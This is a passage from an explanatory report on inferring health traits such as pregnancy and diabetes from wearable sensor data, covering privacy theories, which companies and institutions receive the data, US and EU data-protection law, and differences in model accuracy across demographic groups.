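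Mühlhoff concludes that privacy is a collective matter and that people who supply data have a duty to make sure nobody uses it to harm others. It is hard to see how one wearer could carry out this duty, since removing one person's data would have made no noticeable difference to Apple's behaviour model. The duty better suits those who decide where a finished model goes. A later article also titled *Predictive Privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) calls for regulation of "prediction power", the advantage that platform companies gain over the rest of society.

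### What inference is good for

Most people will never have a laboratory test of VO2max, so even a rough estimate from a watch is useful to them. Spathis and colleagues note that the heart's response to exercise strongly predicts heart disease and death from any cause, and they hope that cheap sensors will let researchers monitor fitness across whole populations. An alert from a watch could also lead someone with undiagnosed diabetes, who may feel well for years, to get the blood test that confirms it.

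The OpenMHC results on medical conditions limit both these hopes and the corresponding fears. Where watch data adds little to what age, sex and BMI already show, neither a doctor nor an insurer learns much from it.

None of the main accounts rules out inference altogether. Nissenbaum has no presumption against the flow of information, and she would override a patient's wishes so that public health officials could trace a contagious disease. Wachter and Mittelstadt reject letting people stop companies from building models. Mühlhoff cites the link between smoking and cancer as beneficial knowledge that came from many people's medical histories. A ban on inferring pregnancy from a watch would keep the information from the woman wearing it as well as from her employer.

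### Five hard cases

Suppose the watch does the calculation itself and tells only its wearer that she may be pregnant. Contextual integrity gives little reason to object, because no one else receives the information. For Mühlhoff it would matter whether she had agreed to the prediction by switching the feature on, since he recognises that people may not want to know certain things about their own health. An alert she didn't ask for may distress her if she has recently miscarried. Most alerts could also be false alarms, and Wachter and Mittelstadt would expect the company to address that before launch. An optional feature that states its error rate plainly seems acceptable on all three accounts, provided that the result stays on the watch.

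It is harder to argue that an inference violates privacy when the inference is false. If an employer's fitness scheme wrongly flags a woman as pregnant and her manager passes her over, the model has not produced a private fact about her, because she isn't pregnant. The argument has to start from the broader claim that privacy covers what others come to believe about her from her data. Mühlhoff's definition already includes false predictions, and the harm is clear enough to count under Solove's approach. Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal would let her contest the flag, but she would have to tell her employer that she isn't pregnant, which she was also entitled to keep private.

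A company might compute an accurate pregnancy score for every customer, store the scores and never read or use them. This is not a violation under Mühlhoff's 2021 definition, and under contextual integrity there is no new recipient. Focusing on risk gives a clearer answer. The company has put its customers in danger without yet harming them, because someone could steal the scores, or buy the company and start using them. If the company deletes the scores immediately, most of the danger disappears, and it is hard to say what the customers have lost.

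A friend who guesses a man's age from his gait is doing roughly what Apple's models do, using a skill learned by watching other people. Anyone who condemns the company has to explain why the friend did nothing wrong. Mainz avoids this difficulty because his principle implies that neither violates the man's privacy if they obtained their information legitimately. Wachter and Mittelstadt's right covers only large-scale data analysis, which excludes the friend but does not explain the moral difference. Nissenbaum offers an explanation in her discussion of video cameras. A person in the street can see a passer-by who is looking at them, but a person on camera cannot see who is watching. Similarly, the man can observe his friend but not the company, which may also keep its estimate for years and pass it on.

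Finally, a volunteer's recordings may help train a model that an insurer later applies to its customers. The customers have the same complaint as the woman with the fitness app. The volunteer's complaint is different, because the model may reveal nothing about her. The right that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose would not help her, since it belongs to the person an inference is about. She has a stronger case under contextual integrity if the researchers promised to restrict how they used her data, as Engelmann and Nissenbaum say academic researchers do. Mühlhoff worries that she has unintentionally helped to expose other people. He warns that promises of anonymity make this more likely, because volunteers who feel safe about their own records may not realise they are helping to predict sensitive facts about people who never agreed to take part.

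## Who receives wearable data and what the law protects

Many privacy arguments depend on who learns the result of an inference. A watch or ring sends its readings to an app on the wearer's phone, which usually copies them to the maker's servers. If the wearer connects an account, the readings may also go to a running app, an insurer's rewards programme, an employer's fitness scheme, a research team or a chatbot. Police can demand a copy from any company that holds one. Each recipient could run a model on the data it receives, and in the United States the law that applies often depends more on who the recipient is than on what the model finds.

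### What the makers promise

*Most Smart Watches, Rings, and Bands Lack Basic Transparency Reports* (Klosowski, 2026) describes a comparison by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, of the ten companies that make most of the watches, rings and bands recommended by review sites. EFF read each company's public policies, then emailed the companies to confirm its findings. It assessed how open they were about government demands for data, including whether they tell users about such demands and publish transparency reports, which are regular counts of those demands. It also assessed their use of end-to-end encryption, which stores data in the cloud in a form that only the user's own devices can read.

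| Maker | Promises to tell users about police requests | Publishes transparency reports | Offers end-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | yes | yes | yes, by default |
| Google (with Fitbit) | yes | yes | no |
| Oura | yes, since June 2026 | no, but considering it | no |
| Whoop | yes | no | no |
| Suunto | no promise found | no, but open to it | no |
| Amazfit, Coros, Garmin, Hume, Polar | no promise found | none found | no |

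The last column matters most for trait inference, because a maker that cannot read the data on its servers cannot run a probe on it there. Most of the other makers encrypt data in transit and in storage, which helps protect it from thieves, but they can still read it themselves. Apple's protection covers only data in its Health app and, as EFF points out, probably ends when the wearer shares that data with another company, such as the exercise app Strava. Apple also lets users keep their health data on the phone and out of the cloud. A few Garmin and Polar watches work without uploading anything, though some lose features.

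EFF did not score what the companies infer or what they share with other businesses, so a company can do well in the table and still analyse user data extensively for commercial purposes. Another study, summarised by Notebookcheck, scored makers' data-protection practices and rated Huawei, Wyze and Xiaomi as high risk, partly because they do not explain their data collection clearly.

### Insurers, employers and advertisers

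EFF also writes that many makers share data with third parties "for marketing or to influence insurance rates", but gives no examples of either kind of sharing. It adds that some makers use the data to train AI models. There is good evidence that insurers and employers use wearable data that people knowingly share, but evidence that they use it to infer undisclosed traits is much harder to find.

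Life insurers have used wearable data openly for years. The American insurer John Hancock announced in 2018 that all its life policies would include a programme that rewards exercise, which customers can record with a fitness tracker. Customers choose to share their activity and know what they get in return. In the same year Munich Re, which insures other insurers, published research showing that daily step counts help rank people by risk of death, even after allowing for age, sex and smoking. The research shows that the industry is interested in such inferences, but not that any insurer has used one to price a policy.

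In January 2025 Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its data company, Arity. The state alleges that Arity paid app developers to include code that collected location, accelerometer and gyroscope readings from people's phones, and that insurers used the resulting driving scores to set car insurance prices. If the allegations are true, the companies secretly used motion-sensor data to infer how people drive, though not anything about their bodies.

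Many employers run fitness schemes that reward staff for taking enough steps. The best-known case of inferring pregnancies among employees did not use step counts. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2016 that Castlight Health, a company that employers hire to manage health benefits, looked for women who had stopped filling birth control prescriptions or had searched its app for fertility information. Castlight used these signs to estimate who might soon become pregnant and sent those women advice, but employers saw only totals.

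In advertising, the clearest cases involve facts that users entered themselves. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, alleged that the company behind the period-tracking app Flo had shared information about users' pregnancies with Facebook, Google and others after promising to keep it private. Regulators have also worried about data from wearables. In 2020, the European Commission allowed Google to buy Fitbit only after Google promised not to use European users' Fitbit health data for advertising for ten years.

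None of these is a confirmed case of an insurer, employer or advertiser using watch data to infer an illness or pregnancy that the wearer had not disclosed, and EFF does not report one either. This is only weak reassurance, because a company has little reason to announce that it makes such inferences, and a customer who sees a higher price or a pram advert cannot tell what caused it.

### Doctors, courts and chatbots

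Fewer patients share wearable data with their doctors than say they are willing to. *Everyone says they want to share wearable data with doctors* (McNeal, 2026) reports on a survey by doctors at Yale that covered 17,395 people in 2020, 2022 and 2024. The share who used a wearable rose from 30.2% to 41.1%. In 2024, 73.4% were willing to share their data with a clinician, down from 81.3% in 2020, but only 19.2% had done so in the past year. Researchers receive data from volunteers who sign a consent form, as in the Apple and Stanford studies.

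Courts have used heart-rate and step data to work out where people were and what they were doing. In Connecticut, a Fitbit recorded Connie Dabate walking around her home after the time her husband said an intruder had shot her, and a jury convicted him of murder in 2022. Penlink, a surveillance company, promotes wearables to the police as an "overlooked source", according to EFF. It is hard to know how often the police ask for this data. The journalist Zack Whittaker wrote in This Week in Security that Oura would not tell him how many legal demands it had received.

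AI assistants are the newest recipients of wearable data. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced a health section in ChatGPT, to which users can connect their Apple Health records. A fitness app computes the measures its developers built into it, but a chatbot will try to answer almost any question about the data. Users request most of these inferences themselves. Privacy depends on what the company keeps afterwards and whether it uses the records for anything else.

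### HIPAA and the Federal Trade Commission

The privacy rules of the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) apply to most healthcare providers, health insurance plans, and companies that handle records on their behalf, but not to a company that sells watches directly to the public. HIPAA can therefore protect a heart-rate reading in a hospital's files but not the same reading on the watchmaker's servers. If the hospital hands out the watches and hires the maker to process the readings, HIPAA covers the maker's copy too. It also covers a workplace fitness scheme that is part of the employer's health plan, but not one that the employer runs separately.

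HIPAA treats inferred facts the same as disclosed ones. An insurance plan that infers a pregnancy must protect that conclusion like any other health record, but a fitness app that infers the same thing has no duty under HIPAA. Senator Bill Cassidy introduced a bill in November 2025 that would extend similar protections to health apps and wearables. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before newly elected members take office in January 2027.

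The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule applies to apps and devices outside HIPAA that keep health records for their users. The FTC amended the rule in 2024 to make clear that a breach includes any disclosure the user did not authorise, as well as theft by hackers. In explaining the change, it counted health facts inferred from other information, such as location or purchases, as health information. An app that sold pregnancy estimates without permission would therefore probably have to notify the affected users and the FTC, or risk a fine. The FTC has used the rule against the prescription discount site GoodRx, which paid $1.5 million in 2023, and the ovulation app Premom. Both had shared users' health information with other companies. However, the rule does not restrict inference itself or disclosures that users authorise.

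The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In December 2024 it accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling sensitive characteristics, including health decisions, that it had inferred from people's locations. This is the closest federal precedent for acting against a company that sells traits inferred from watch data, but Gravy Analytics settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's argument.

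Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, supported much of that case but objected to treating the inferences as unfair in themselves. He argued that the law restricts how companies obtain and sell sensitive location data, but not what someone may conclude from data obtained lawfully. His view is very close to Mainz's Inference Principle. Ferguson became chairman the following month, so the Gravy Analytics case is an uncertain guide to what the FTC will do next.

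### Washington's law on inferred health data

Washington State passed the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) to protect health data that HIPAA does not cover. The act defines "consumer health data" as information that can be linked to a person and identifies their past, present or future health status. This includes vital signs and measurements of bodily functions, so the act covers a pulse recording even if a company infers nothing from it. It also covers health information that a company derives from non-health data by any means, including machine learning.

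The act's definition of "collect" includes "infer" and "derive". A company that infers a pregnancy has therefore collected health data, even if the woman had already agreed to share the data behind the inference. It needs either her consent to that collection for a specified purpose or a good argument that the inference was necessary for a service she requested. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. If the company later wants to use her data for a purpose it had not disclosed, it has to ask again.

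In its guidance *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (2025), the Washington State Attorney General's Office treats a retailer's "pregnancy prediction score", as in the Target story, as protected health data, even though the purchases used to calculate it were not. Under the guidance, non-health data is covered only if the company uses it to link a person to a health condition. Toilet paper purchases are not normally covered, for example, but an app that tracks digestion is.

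The act probably covers wrong inferences too. It applies to information that a company uses to "associate" a person with a health condition, and a company that flags a woman as pregnant has made that association even if she isn't. The many women whom a pregnancy model flags by mistake would therefore have the same rights as those it flags correctly.

The law has gaps, some of them large:

- It does not protect people acting as employees, so a worker cannot use it against an employer's fitness scheme.
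- It exempts information governed by the privacy rules of the state's insurance commissioner or by the federal law on credit reports.
- It does not apply to government agencies, or to research in the public interest that an ethics board oversees.
- Someone who buys the whole company can acquire its health data without the signed permission that a sale would normally require, though the buyer has to follow the act afterwards.
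- Estimates of age, sex or personality are not obviously information about health status.

The act exempts deidentified data only if nobody could reasonably use it to infer information about a person or link it to them. Deleting names from a week of wrist recordings would probably not meet that standard, given how well walking data can identify people. The act also protects biometric data, which includes gait patterns that contain identifying information.

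### What counts as health data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost every organisation that handles data about identifiable people, so protection depends much less on whether the recipient is a hospital or a watchmaker. Article 9 gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including data about health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. A company may process such data only under a listed exception, which for a fitness app is normally explicit consent. Age and sex are not special categories, but the ordinary rules on personal data still apply to them.

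The EU Court of Justice decided in 2022 that inferred traits can fall under Article 9. The case, C-184/20, came from Lithuania, where certain people had to file declarations of interests that named their spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. Readers can deduce someone's sexual orientation from a spouse's name, even though the name doesn't state it. CEE Legal Matters' *CJEU strikes again this time targeting special data* describes the test as whether someone could discover the trait by "comparison or deduction". According to the law firm Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the ruling covers any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal" a sensitive trait.

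Readers of a declaration can be fairly sure what a spouse's name implies, but a model's output is only a probability. A second case, C-21/23, is more helpful on that point. In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024), the CJEU considered a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines through an online marketplace. The customer might have been buying them for somebody else, and the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had considered any conclusion about the customer's health too hypothetical. The judges disagreed, holding that the orders were health data even if the medicines were meant for the customer "only with a certain degree of probability", as quoted in the law firm Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*.

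The court did not say how high the probability has to be. Someone who orders a medicine probably takes it, but a woman flagged by the pregnancy model has only about a 13% chance of being pregnant. A company could argue that such a weak guess reveals nothing about her health. That argument is hard to reconcile with the purpose of Article 9, which the court stressed, because the company would be selling the guess as information about her pregnancy.

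Europe and Washington therefore treat unanalysed accelerometer data differently. In Washington, a week of step counts becomes health data when a company uses it to infer something about health. Under the EU court's wording, it may be health data as soon as somebody *could* use it that way. The European test protects people before anyone builds a model, which is useful when a company stores recordings for years. But it also covers more data each time inference improves, which is Solove's objection to such categories. In 2015, European regulators suggested a compromise. They advised that the steps from a single walk are not health data if the app cannot combine them with anything else, but that sensor data is health data if someone can draw conclusions about a person's health from it. The EU court has not ruled on how its test applies to accelerometers.

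Authorities enforce Article 9 even against companies that never asked people for sensitive information. The EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026) describes an October 2026 decision against Xandr, an advertising company that Microsoft now owns. Xandr had processed advertising identifiers and internet addresses of people who used Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. The Norwegian authority held that the fact that someone used the app was itself data about their sexual orientation. Xandr had relied on consent obtained by Grindr, which was invalid, and the authority ruled that each company involved must check consent for itself. The case took more than six years from the complaint in 2020.

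### Pending changes to EU law

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information might not be personal for a company even if someone else could use it to identify an individual. A company holding wrist recordings without names could then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it. Another change would create an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets, as ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains. A leaked draft would also have limited much of Article 9 to data that reveals a trait directly, which would have undone the 2022 ruling, but the Commission left that limit out of its formal proposal.

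The member states rejected the new definition of personal data. A draft that the campaign group EDRi analysed in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) had already omitted it, and their final negotiating position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition. They would allow sensitive data in AI training with new safeguards, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* records Latvia's objection in March that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. When White wrote, the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, so the existing text still applied.

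Even if the AI exception becomes law, it may be of limited use to a fitness app. The Commission designed it for sensitive data that remains in a training set even though the developer tried to avoid collecting it. A developer who trains a model to detect pregnancy needs the sensitive information, and would have difficulty claiming to have tried to avoid it.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The act defines biometric data broadly enough that pulse and gait recordings may qualify. But the list does not include health, pregnancy, age or sex, so the ban does not apply to most of the traits that researchers have inferred from wearables. In May 2026, Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on amendments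 that would let companies process sensitive data to look for bias in their models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*.

### Rules for work and insurance

Employment and insurance laws mostly restrict the decisions employers and insurers make about people, not what they infer. An American employer with at least 15 employees may not fire a woman because she is pregnant, however it found out. It is less clear whether the same law protects a woman whose employer wrongly believes she is pregnant, which would be a common mistake if the employer relied on a model whose positive predictions are usually wrong.

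The Americans with Disabilities Act also limits what employers may collect. They may require a medical examination only if it is related to the job and necessary for the business, though voluntary health programmes are allowed. In a non-binding fact sheet of December 2024, the federal agency that enforces the Act warned that collecting heart rates or similar readings from a wearable could count as a medical examination. One of its examples of unlawful discrimination was an employer who infers from an employee's heart rate, fatigue or temperature that she is pregnant, then fires her. In the EU, the AI Act bans employers from using biometric data to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

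American health insurers have little use for most inferred traits when they set prices. In the individual and small-group markets, premiums may vary only by age, location, family size and tobacco use. An insurer that inferred a pregnancy or diabetes from a customer's pulse could not charge her more for it. Smoking is the exception, because federal rules let insurers charge smokers up to 50% more. Apple's pulse model detected smoking fairly well, but the rules define a smoker by how often the person has recently used tobacco, so a model's score alone would not justify the higher premium. An insurer could still use the score to decide which customers to question. Separate rules let employers' health plans offer substantial rewards for meeting health targets.

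Life and disability insurers have far more freedom. They routinely ask about illnesses and smoking before setting a price, so an inferred trait would mostly replace an answer the customer gives now. State laws set the limits, which vary. A 2021 Colorado law, for example, prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and several other traits.

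### A pregnancy segment in three places

Suppose a fitness app has 10,000 female users in each of Washington, Texas and Germany. Its developer applies a pregnancy model to their steps and pulse and, as in the earlier calculation, flags 1,132 women in each place, of whom 152 are pregnant. The developer puts the advertising identifiers of the flagged women's phones on a list labelled "expecting mothers" and sells the list to a baby-goods retailer. Advertisers call such a list an audience segment. The women have accepted terms of use that mention "analytics and marketing", and the developer has told them nothing else.

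| | Washington | Texas | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the estimate protected as health data? | yes | unsettled | very probably |
| What the app needs before making the inference | consent for that purpose | consent, if the estimate is "sensitive" | explicit consent |
| What it needs before selling the list | a signed authorisation | the same consent and a public notice, or otherwise only a way to opt out | explicit consent that covers the sale |
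| Who can take action | the attorney general and the women | the attorney general | the data protection authority, the women, competitors and consumer groups |

In Washington, a company could not legally sell a list of women its app infers are pregnant unless each woman signed a document that names the buyer, describes the data and the purpose, and expires after a year. The company could not make its service conditional on her signing. Because the document must describe the data, the company would have to tell her that it had inferred she was pregnant. Few women would sign, and the requirement to name the buyer makes it impractical to offer the list to whoever bids for it.

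A woman in Washington can sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act, but to win she must show an injury to her business or property. Distress at seeing pram adverts after a miscarriage does not qualify. Much enforcement may therefore depend on the attorney general.

Texas is the hardest of the three to predict. Its general privacy law, in force since July 2024, requires consent for processing sensitive data, which includes personal data revealing a "mental or physical health diagnosis". The attorney general could argue that pregnancy is something doctors diagnose and that the list reveals it. The company could reply that no doctor has diagnosed anybody and that most of the women on its list aren't pregnant. If the company is right, it may sell each woman's data until she opts out, which she has little reason to do unless she suspects the list exists. If the company is wrong, the penalty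 is up to $7,500 per violation, or about $8.5 million if each woman counts as one violation, but the state must first give it 30 days to correct the problem.

An older Texas law bans most sales of protected health information and applies to almost anyone who collects or analyses it for profit. But the law takes its definition of that term from HIPAA, which was written for information from doctors, insurers and employers, so a court would have to decide whether an app's own estimate qualifies. The FTC's powers apply in both states, so the app might also have to notify the women there of a breach.

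In Germany, the app has almost certainly broken the GDPR, since a line about analytics and marketing in the terms of use is not explicit consent to an inference about pregnancy. The retailer is also at risk, because after the Xandr decision it could not safely rely on the app's assurance that the women had agreed. The authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the women can claim compensation for distress as well as for lost money. A rival fitness app could also go to court, as a competitor did in the pharmacy case. German law on unfair competition lets companies seek an injunction against rivals who break rules that protect consumers (Fratini, 2024).

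If the app instead keeps the list and shows the women pram adverts itself, the retailer never learns who they are, and Washington's rules on sales no longer apply. Inferring the pregnancies without consent is still illegal in Washington, and German law still requires explicit consent. In Texas, the right to opt out of targeted advertising generally does not cover adverts based on what people do within a company's own app. Unless the estimate counts as sensitive data, the app could probably continue in Texas without asking for consent.

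## Why accuracy differs between groups

A model can be accurate on average and still make far more mistakes on one group than on another. The sensor may get a less clear signal from people in that group, the training data may include few of them, or the diagnoses used as correct answers may be less complete for them. The fix depends on the cause, since a better sensor would not make up for missing diagnoses.

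### What an average can hide

Suppose a watch measures heart rate with an average error of 3 beats a minute for the 900 people in group A and 9 beats for the 100 people in group B. The average error over all 1,000 people is 3.6 beats. A software update then cuts the error to 2.5 beats in group A but raises it to 11 in group B, and the overall average still improves to 3.35. Training that minimises the average error favours such trade-offs, because reducing the error by one beat for everyone in group A lowers the average nine times as much as doing the same for group B.

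A gap between groups can be even harder to see in an overall AUC. Apple's best pregnancy model had an overall AUC of 0.921, but Erturk and colleagues report 0.926 for white participants and 0.713 for Black participants. The AUC is based on comparisons between a pregnant week and a non-pregnant week. Black participants supplied about 2.6% of the pregnant weeks and 5.5% of the others, so only about one comparison in 700 was between two weeks from Black participants. If the model had guessed at random on those comparisons, its overall AUC would barely have changed.

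### Light, skin and movement

Light from a watch crosses the outer layer of the skin twice, going in and coming out. Melanin, the pigment that makes skin dark, absorbs some of it each time, and absorbs green light strongly. If one person's skin lets through half as much light per crossing as another's, the detector receives a quarter as much. The pulse in the signal also shrinks to a quarter, without any drop in the electronic noise. The watch can shine a brighter light, which uses more battery, or use red and infrared light, which melanin absorbs less, as the review *Photoplethysmography in Diverse Skin Tones* notes.

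Several things besides pigment weaken the signal. Moving the arm shifts the sensor and the blood beneath it, and the software can count a runner's steady arm swings as heartbeats. A loose strap lets the sensor shift more and lets in daylight, while a very tight one squeezes blood out of the small vessels. Fat under the skin scatters the sensor's light. A larger error in one group may therefore come from body composition, strap fit or exercise habits instead of skin colour.

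Researchers usually test heart-rate accuracy by comparing a watch with an electrical chest sensor, and their results on skin tone conflict. DAIC's *How Accurate is Smartwatch Heart Data?* (2022) describes a review of ten studies with 469 participants, which suggested that watches may be less accurate on darker skin. Four of the studies found a significant loss of accuracy, and four found no effect. Muoio's *Duke study* reports that researchers at Duke University tested 53 people and found no significant effect of skin tone, although accuracy did vary with the device and the type of activity.

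Most of these studies are too small to rule out a moderate difference. *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* (Hung, Serwa and colleagues, 2025) compared a Fitbit with a chest strap at rest and on an exercise bike. The study had 25 participants, four or five from each of six skin types, according to the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute (2024). If the average error varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 beats per minute, a comparison of nine people with light skin and nine with dark skin would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 7 beats, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

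The usual measure of skin tone is also crude. The Fitzpatrick scale sorts skin into six types by how easily it burns and tans, and participants often rate themselves. Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, point out that earlier studies had not measured melanin, so they measured the skin colour of 28 adults with a colorimeter. Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026), in *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones*, examined both body mass and skin tone, testing four brands of watch on 58 people riding exercise bikes. This design can help separate the effects of the two, but it leaves out people with the lightest and darkest skin. A typical test of a consumer watch includes nobody with type V or VI skin.

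Icenhower, Murphy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Investigating the accuracy of Garmin PPG sensors on differing skin types* that researchers must keep repeating such tests because manufacturers keep changing their devices. The studies so far don't settle whether skin tone affects heart-rate readings, and the answer may differ between watches and between rest and exercise.

The evidence on blood oxygen is much stronger. A pulse oximeter estimates oxygen by comparing how much red and infrared light the blood absorbs, so anything that affects one more than the other can distort the result. Sjoding and colleagues showed in 2020 that oximeters in American hospitals missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. That result does not apply to heart rate, because a watch only has to detect the beats to measure it.

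A model that estimates age or diabetes from PPG probably uses the shape of the pulse wave. Noise can blur the wave's small second bump while leaving the main peaks clear enough to count for heart rate. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* (2026) makes this argument about blood pressure, which also depends on the wave's height and shape, and describes the bias as plausible but not demonstrated. A watch that passes a heart-rate test on dark skin could therefore still be less accurate at inferring traits from PPG, although melanin does not affect its accelerometer.

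### Who ends up in the data

Participants in both large American studies are mostly male and white. In Apple's training data, 35.8% of people are women, 79.1% are white and 5.7% are Black, while about 13% of the US population is Black. Erturk and colleagues acknowledge that women, older adults, and racial and ethnic minorities are under-represented. In Stanford's OpenMHC data, 77.1% of the participants who recorded their sex are male. Of the 11,894 participants, 3,769 reported their ethnicity, and 82.4% of those are white.

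People drop out of such a dataset at every stage. When the Stanford study launched, participants had to own an iPhone and speak English. Schuetz and colleagues count 65,335 people who began to enrol, 16,993 who contributed sensor data, and 11,894 who agreed to share it with outside researchers. The 5,941 with at least one usable day of data are about 9% of those who began.

Giving people a watch doesn't entirely remove this selection. The Framingham Heart Study, which has followed families in a Massachusetts town since 1948, invited its members to join a digital study, according to *Association of Smartwatch-Based Heart Rate and Physical Activity With Cardiorespiratory Fitness Measures*. Participants had to speak English and have a smartphone, and only those with an iPhone were offered an Apple Watch.

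Dropout can make the imbalance worse. Schuetz and colleagues cite an analysis of eight remote studies with 109,914 participants, in which ethnic minorities were over-represented among the people who took part least. In Apple's study, 34% of participants had stopped sharing one type of watch data within a year, which made the remaining group less balanced than the original one.

Wear-time rules exclude people who often take the watch off, perhaps because their work forbids watches or an old battery needs frequent charging. Schuetz and colleagues tested several thresholds and concluded that the choice of threshold made little difference to who was included. Requiring 18 hours of wear a day raised the average age from 44.4 to 46.1 and the share with cardiovascular disease from 10.9% to 14.1%. The share of men changed by less than two percentage points. The researchers did not report the effect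 on ethnic makeup.

When a group is small in the training data, the model has fewer examples to learn from, and the records of people in that group can also be distorted. Apple's behaviour model fills missing measurements with the average for all participants, most of whom are men, so a woman without a VO2max reading receives a value that is probably too high for her. Older watches leave more measurements missing. For example, wrist temperature requires a recent watch, and only about 10% of participants had any reading of it.

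Differences in accuracy are hard to measure when the test data include few people from a group. The OpenMHC test group includes 29 people who reported being Black. At the dataset's overall rate of diabetes, about two of them would have it, which is far too few to measure a model's accuracy. Schuetz and colleagues therefore report no results by ethnicity.

### Who has a diagnosis

Most medical labels record what participants say a doctor has told them. Someone with diabetes who has never had a blood test will truthfully answer no. This happens more often among people who have no insurance, live far from a clinic or avoid doctors, so more cases will go unrecorded in groups with less access to care.

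Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people, of whom 200 have diabetes. Doctors have diagnosed 90% of the cases in group A but 60% in group B. A model works equally well in both groups, flagging 160 of the 200 people with diabetes and 80 of the 800 without it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 240 | 240 |
| Flagged people who have diabetes | 160 | 160 |
| Flagged people with a diagnosis | 144 | 96 |
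| Flags that look right, judged by diagnoses | 60% | 40% |
| Flags that are right | 67% | 67% |

The researchers would conclude that the model is worse for group B, although it has found 64 undiagnosed cases there. Training on these labels does more damage, because 80 people in group B who show signs of diabetes are labelled healthy. The model learns to associate those signs with good health, and if it can recognise members of the group, it may learn to give them lower scores. A company that used the model to decide whom to offer blood tests would then miss the people who most need one.

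Medical records solve only part of the problem. Apple's blood results for diabetes, for example, exist only for people whose doctors ordered the test. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also note in *Learning Longitudinal Health Representations from EHR and Wearable Data* that gaps in health records are often not random. Apple's study has both questionnaires and blood results, so researchers could use it to count the participants in each group who had diabetic blood sugar but no diagnosis. Until someone does this, the size of this effect in wearable data is unknown.

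### Apple's and Stanford's results by group

Erturk and colleagues scored five tasks separately by ethnicity. The table shows the AUC of the model that combines pulse and behaviour. The last column is calculated from the group sizes and rates they report.

| Task | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Positive cases among Black participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 0.926 | 0.713 | 0.841 | 0.737 | about 50 weeks |
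| Respiratory infection | 0.762 | 0.633 | 0.690 | 0.756 | about 290 weeks |
| Heart failure | 0.873 | 0.811 | 0.900 | 0.828 | 18 people |
| Smoking | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.759 | 0.732 | 105 people |
| Takes calcium-channel blockers | 0.778 | 0.794 | 0.786 | 0.784 | 101 people |

The accuracy gap between groups is widest for pregnancy, but the evidence for it is some of the weakest. One pregnancy can supply more than 40 positive weeks, so the 50 positive weeks from Black participants may come from only two women. If one of them had an unusual pulse, that alone could explain why the pulse model scored 0.532 for Black participants, close to chance. The simple baseline scored 0.823 for this group, better than any of Apple's newer models.

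The gap for infections is more convincing because the 95% intervals do not overlap (0.600 to 0.664 for Black participants and 0.756 to 0.768 for white participants). The behaviour model had a similar gap (0.645 against 0.749) without using the pulse waveform, so poor optical signals are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Participants reported their own infections, so differences in who reports a mild cold could also lower the score.

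Used alone, the pulse model detected smoking about as well in Black participants as in white participants (0.807 and 0.804). The same was true for use of calcium-channel blockers, a type of blood-pressure medicine (0.788 and 0.782). These results are evidence against the idea that skin pigment generally ruins the waveform, but only indirect evidence, because people who identify as Black vary widely in skin tone.

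Whether the combined model performed better for men or women depended on the task. It detected infections better in men (0.776 against 0.727) and smoking better in women (0.856 against 0.783).

Models did worse for women more consistently in the OpenMHC imputation test, in which they fill in hidden parts of a day's recording. Schuetz and colleagues compared 15 methods with a simple rule that repeats the last known value, and scored each method for men, women, people under 40 and people aged 40 or over. Women had the lowest score of the four groups for 14 of the 15 methods. The best method removed 63.1% of the simple rule's error for women and 65.3% for men.

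The male majority in the training data cannot fully explain this result. Linear interpolation, which joins the readings on either side of a gap with a straight line and uses no data from other people, also scored slightly lower for women (20.0% against 21.8% for men). Each score is relative to the simple rule's error in the same group, so a lower score may mean that the rule works better for women, not that the method makes larger errors. All 15 methods were tested on the same 343 women, so the 14 results are far from independent. Some methods scored higher for women than for men when predicting health and behaviour.

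### Whether fine-tuning narrows the gap

Companies that adopt a foundation model often fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on data from their own devices or customers. In *FairTune*, Panchumarthi, Kataria and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects heart-rate errors for men and women. They fine-tuned PPG-GPT, a model trained on recordings from intensive care, on one of three datasets and tested it on another. The datasets came from a wristband, a smartphone camera and hospital monitors.

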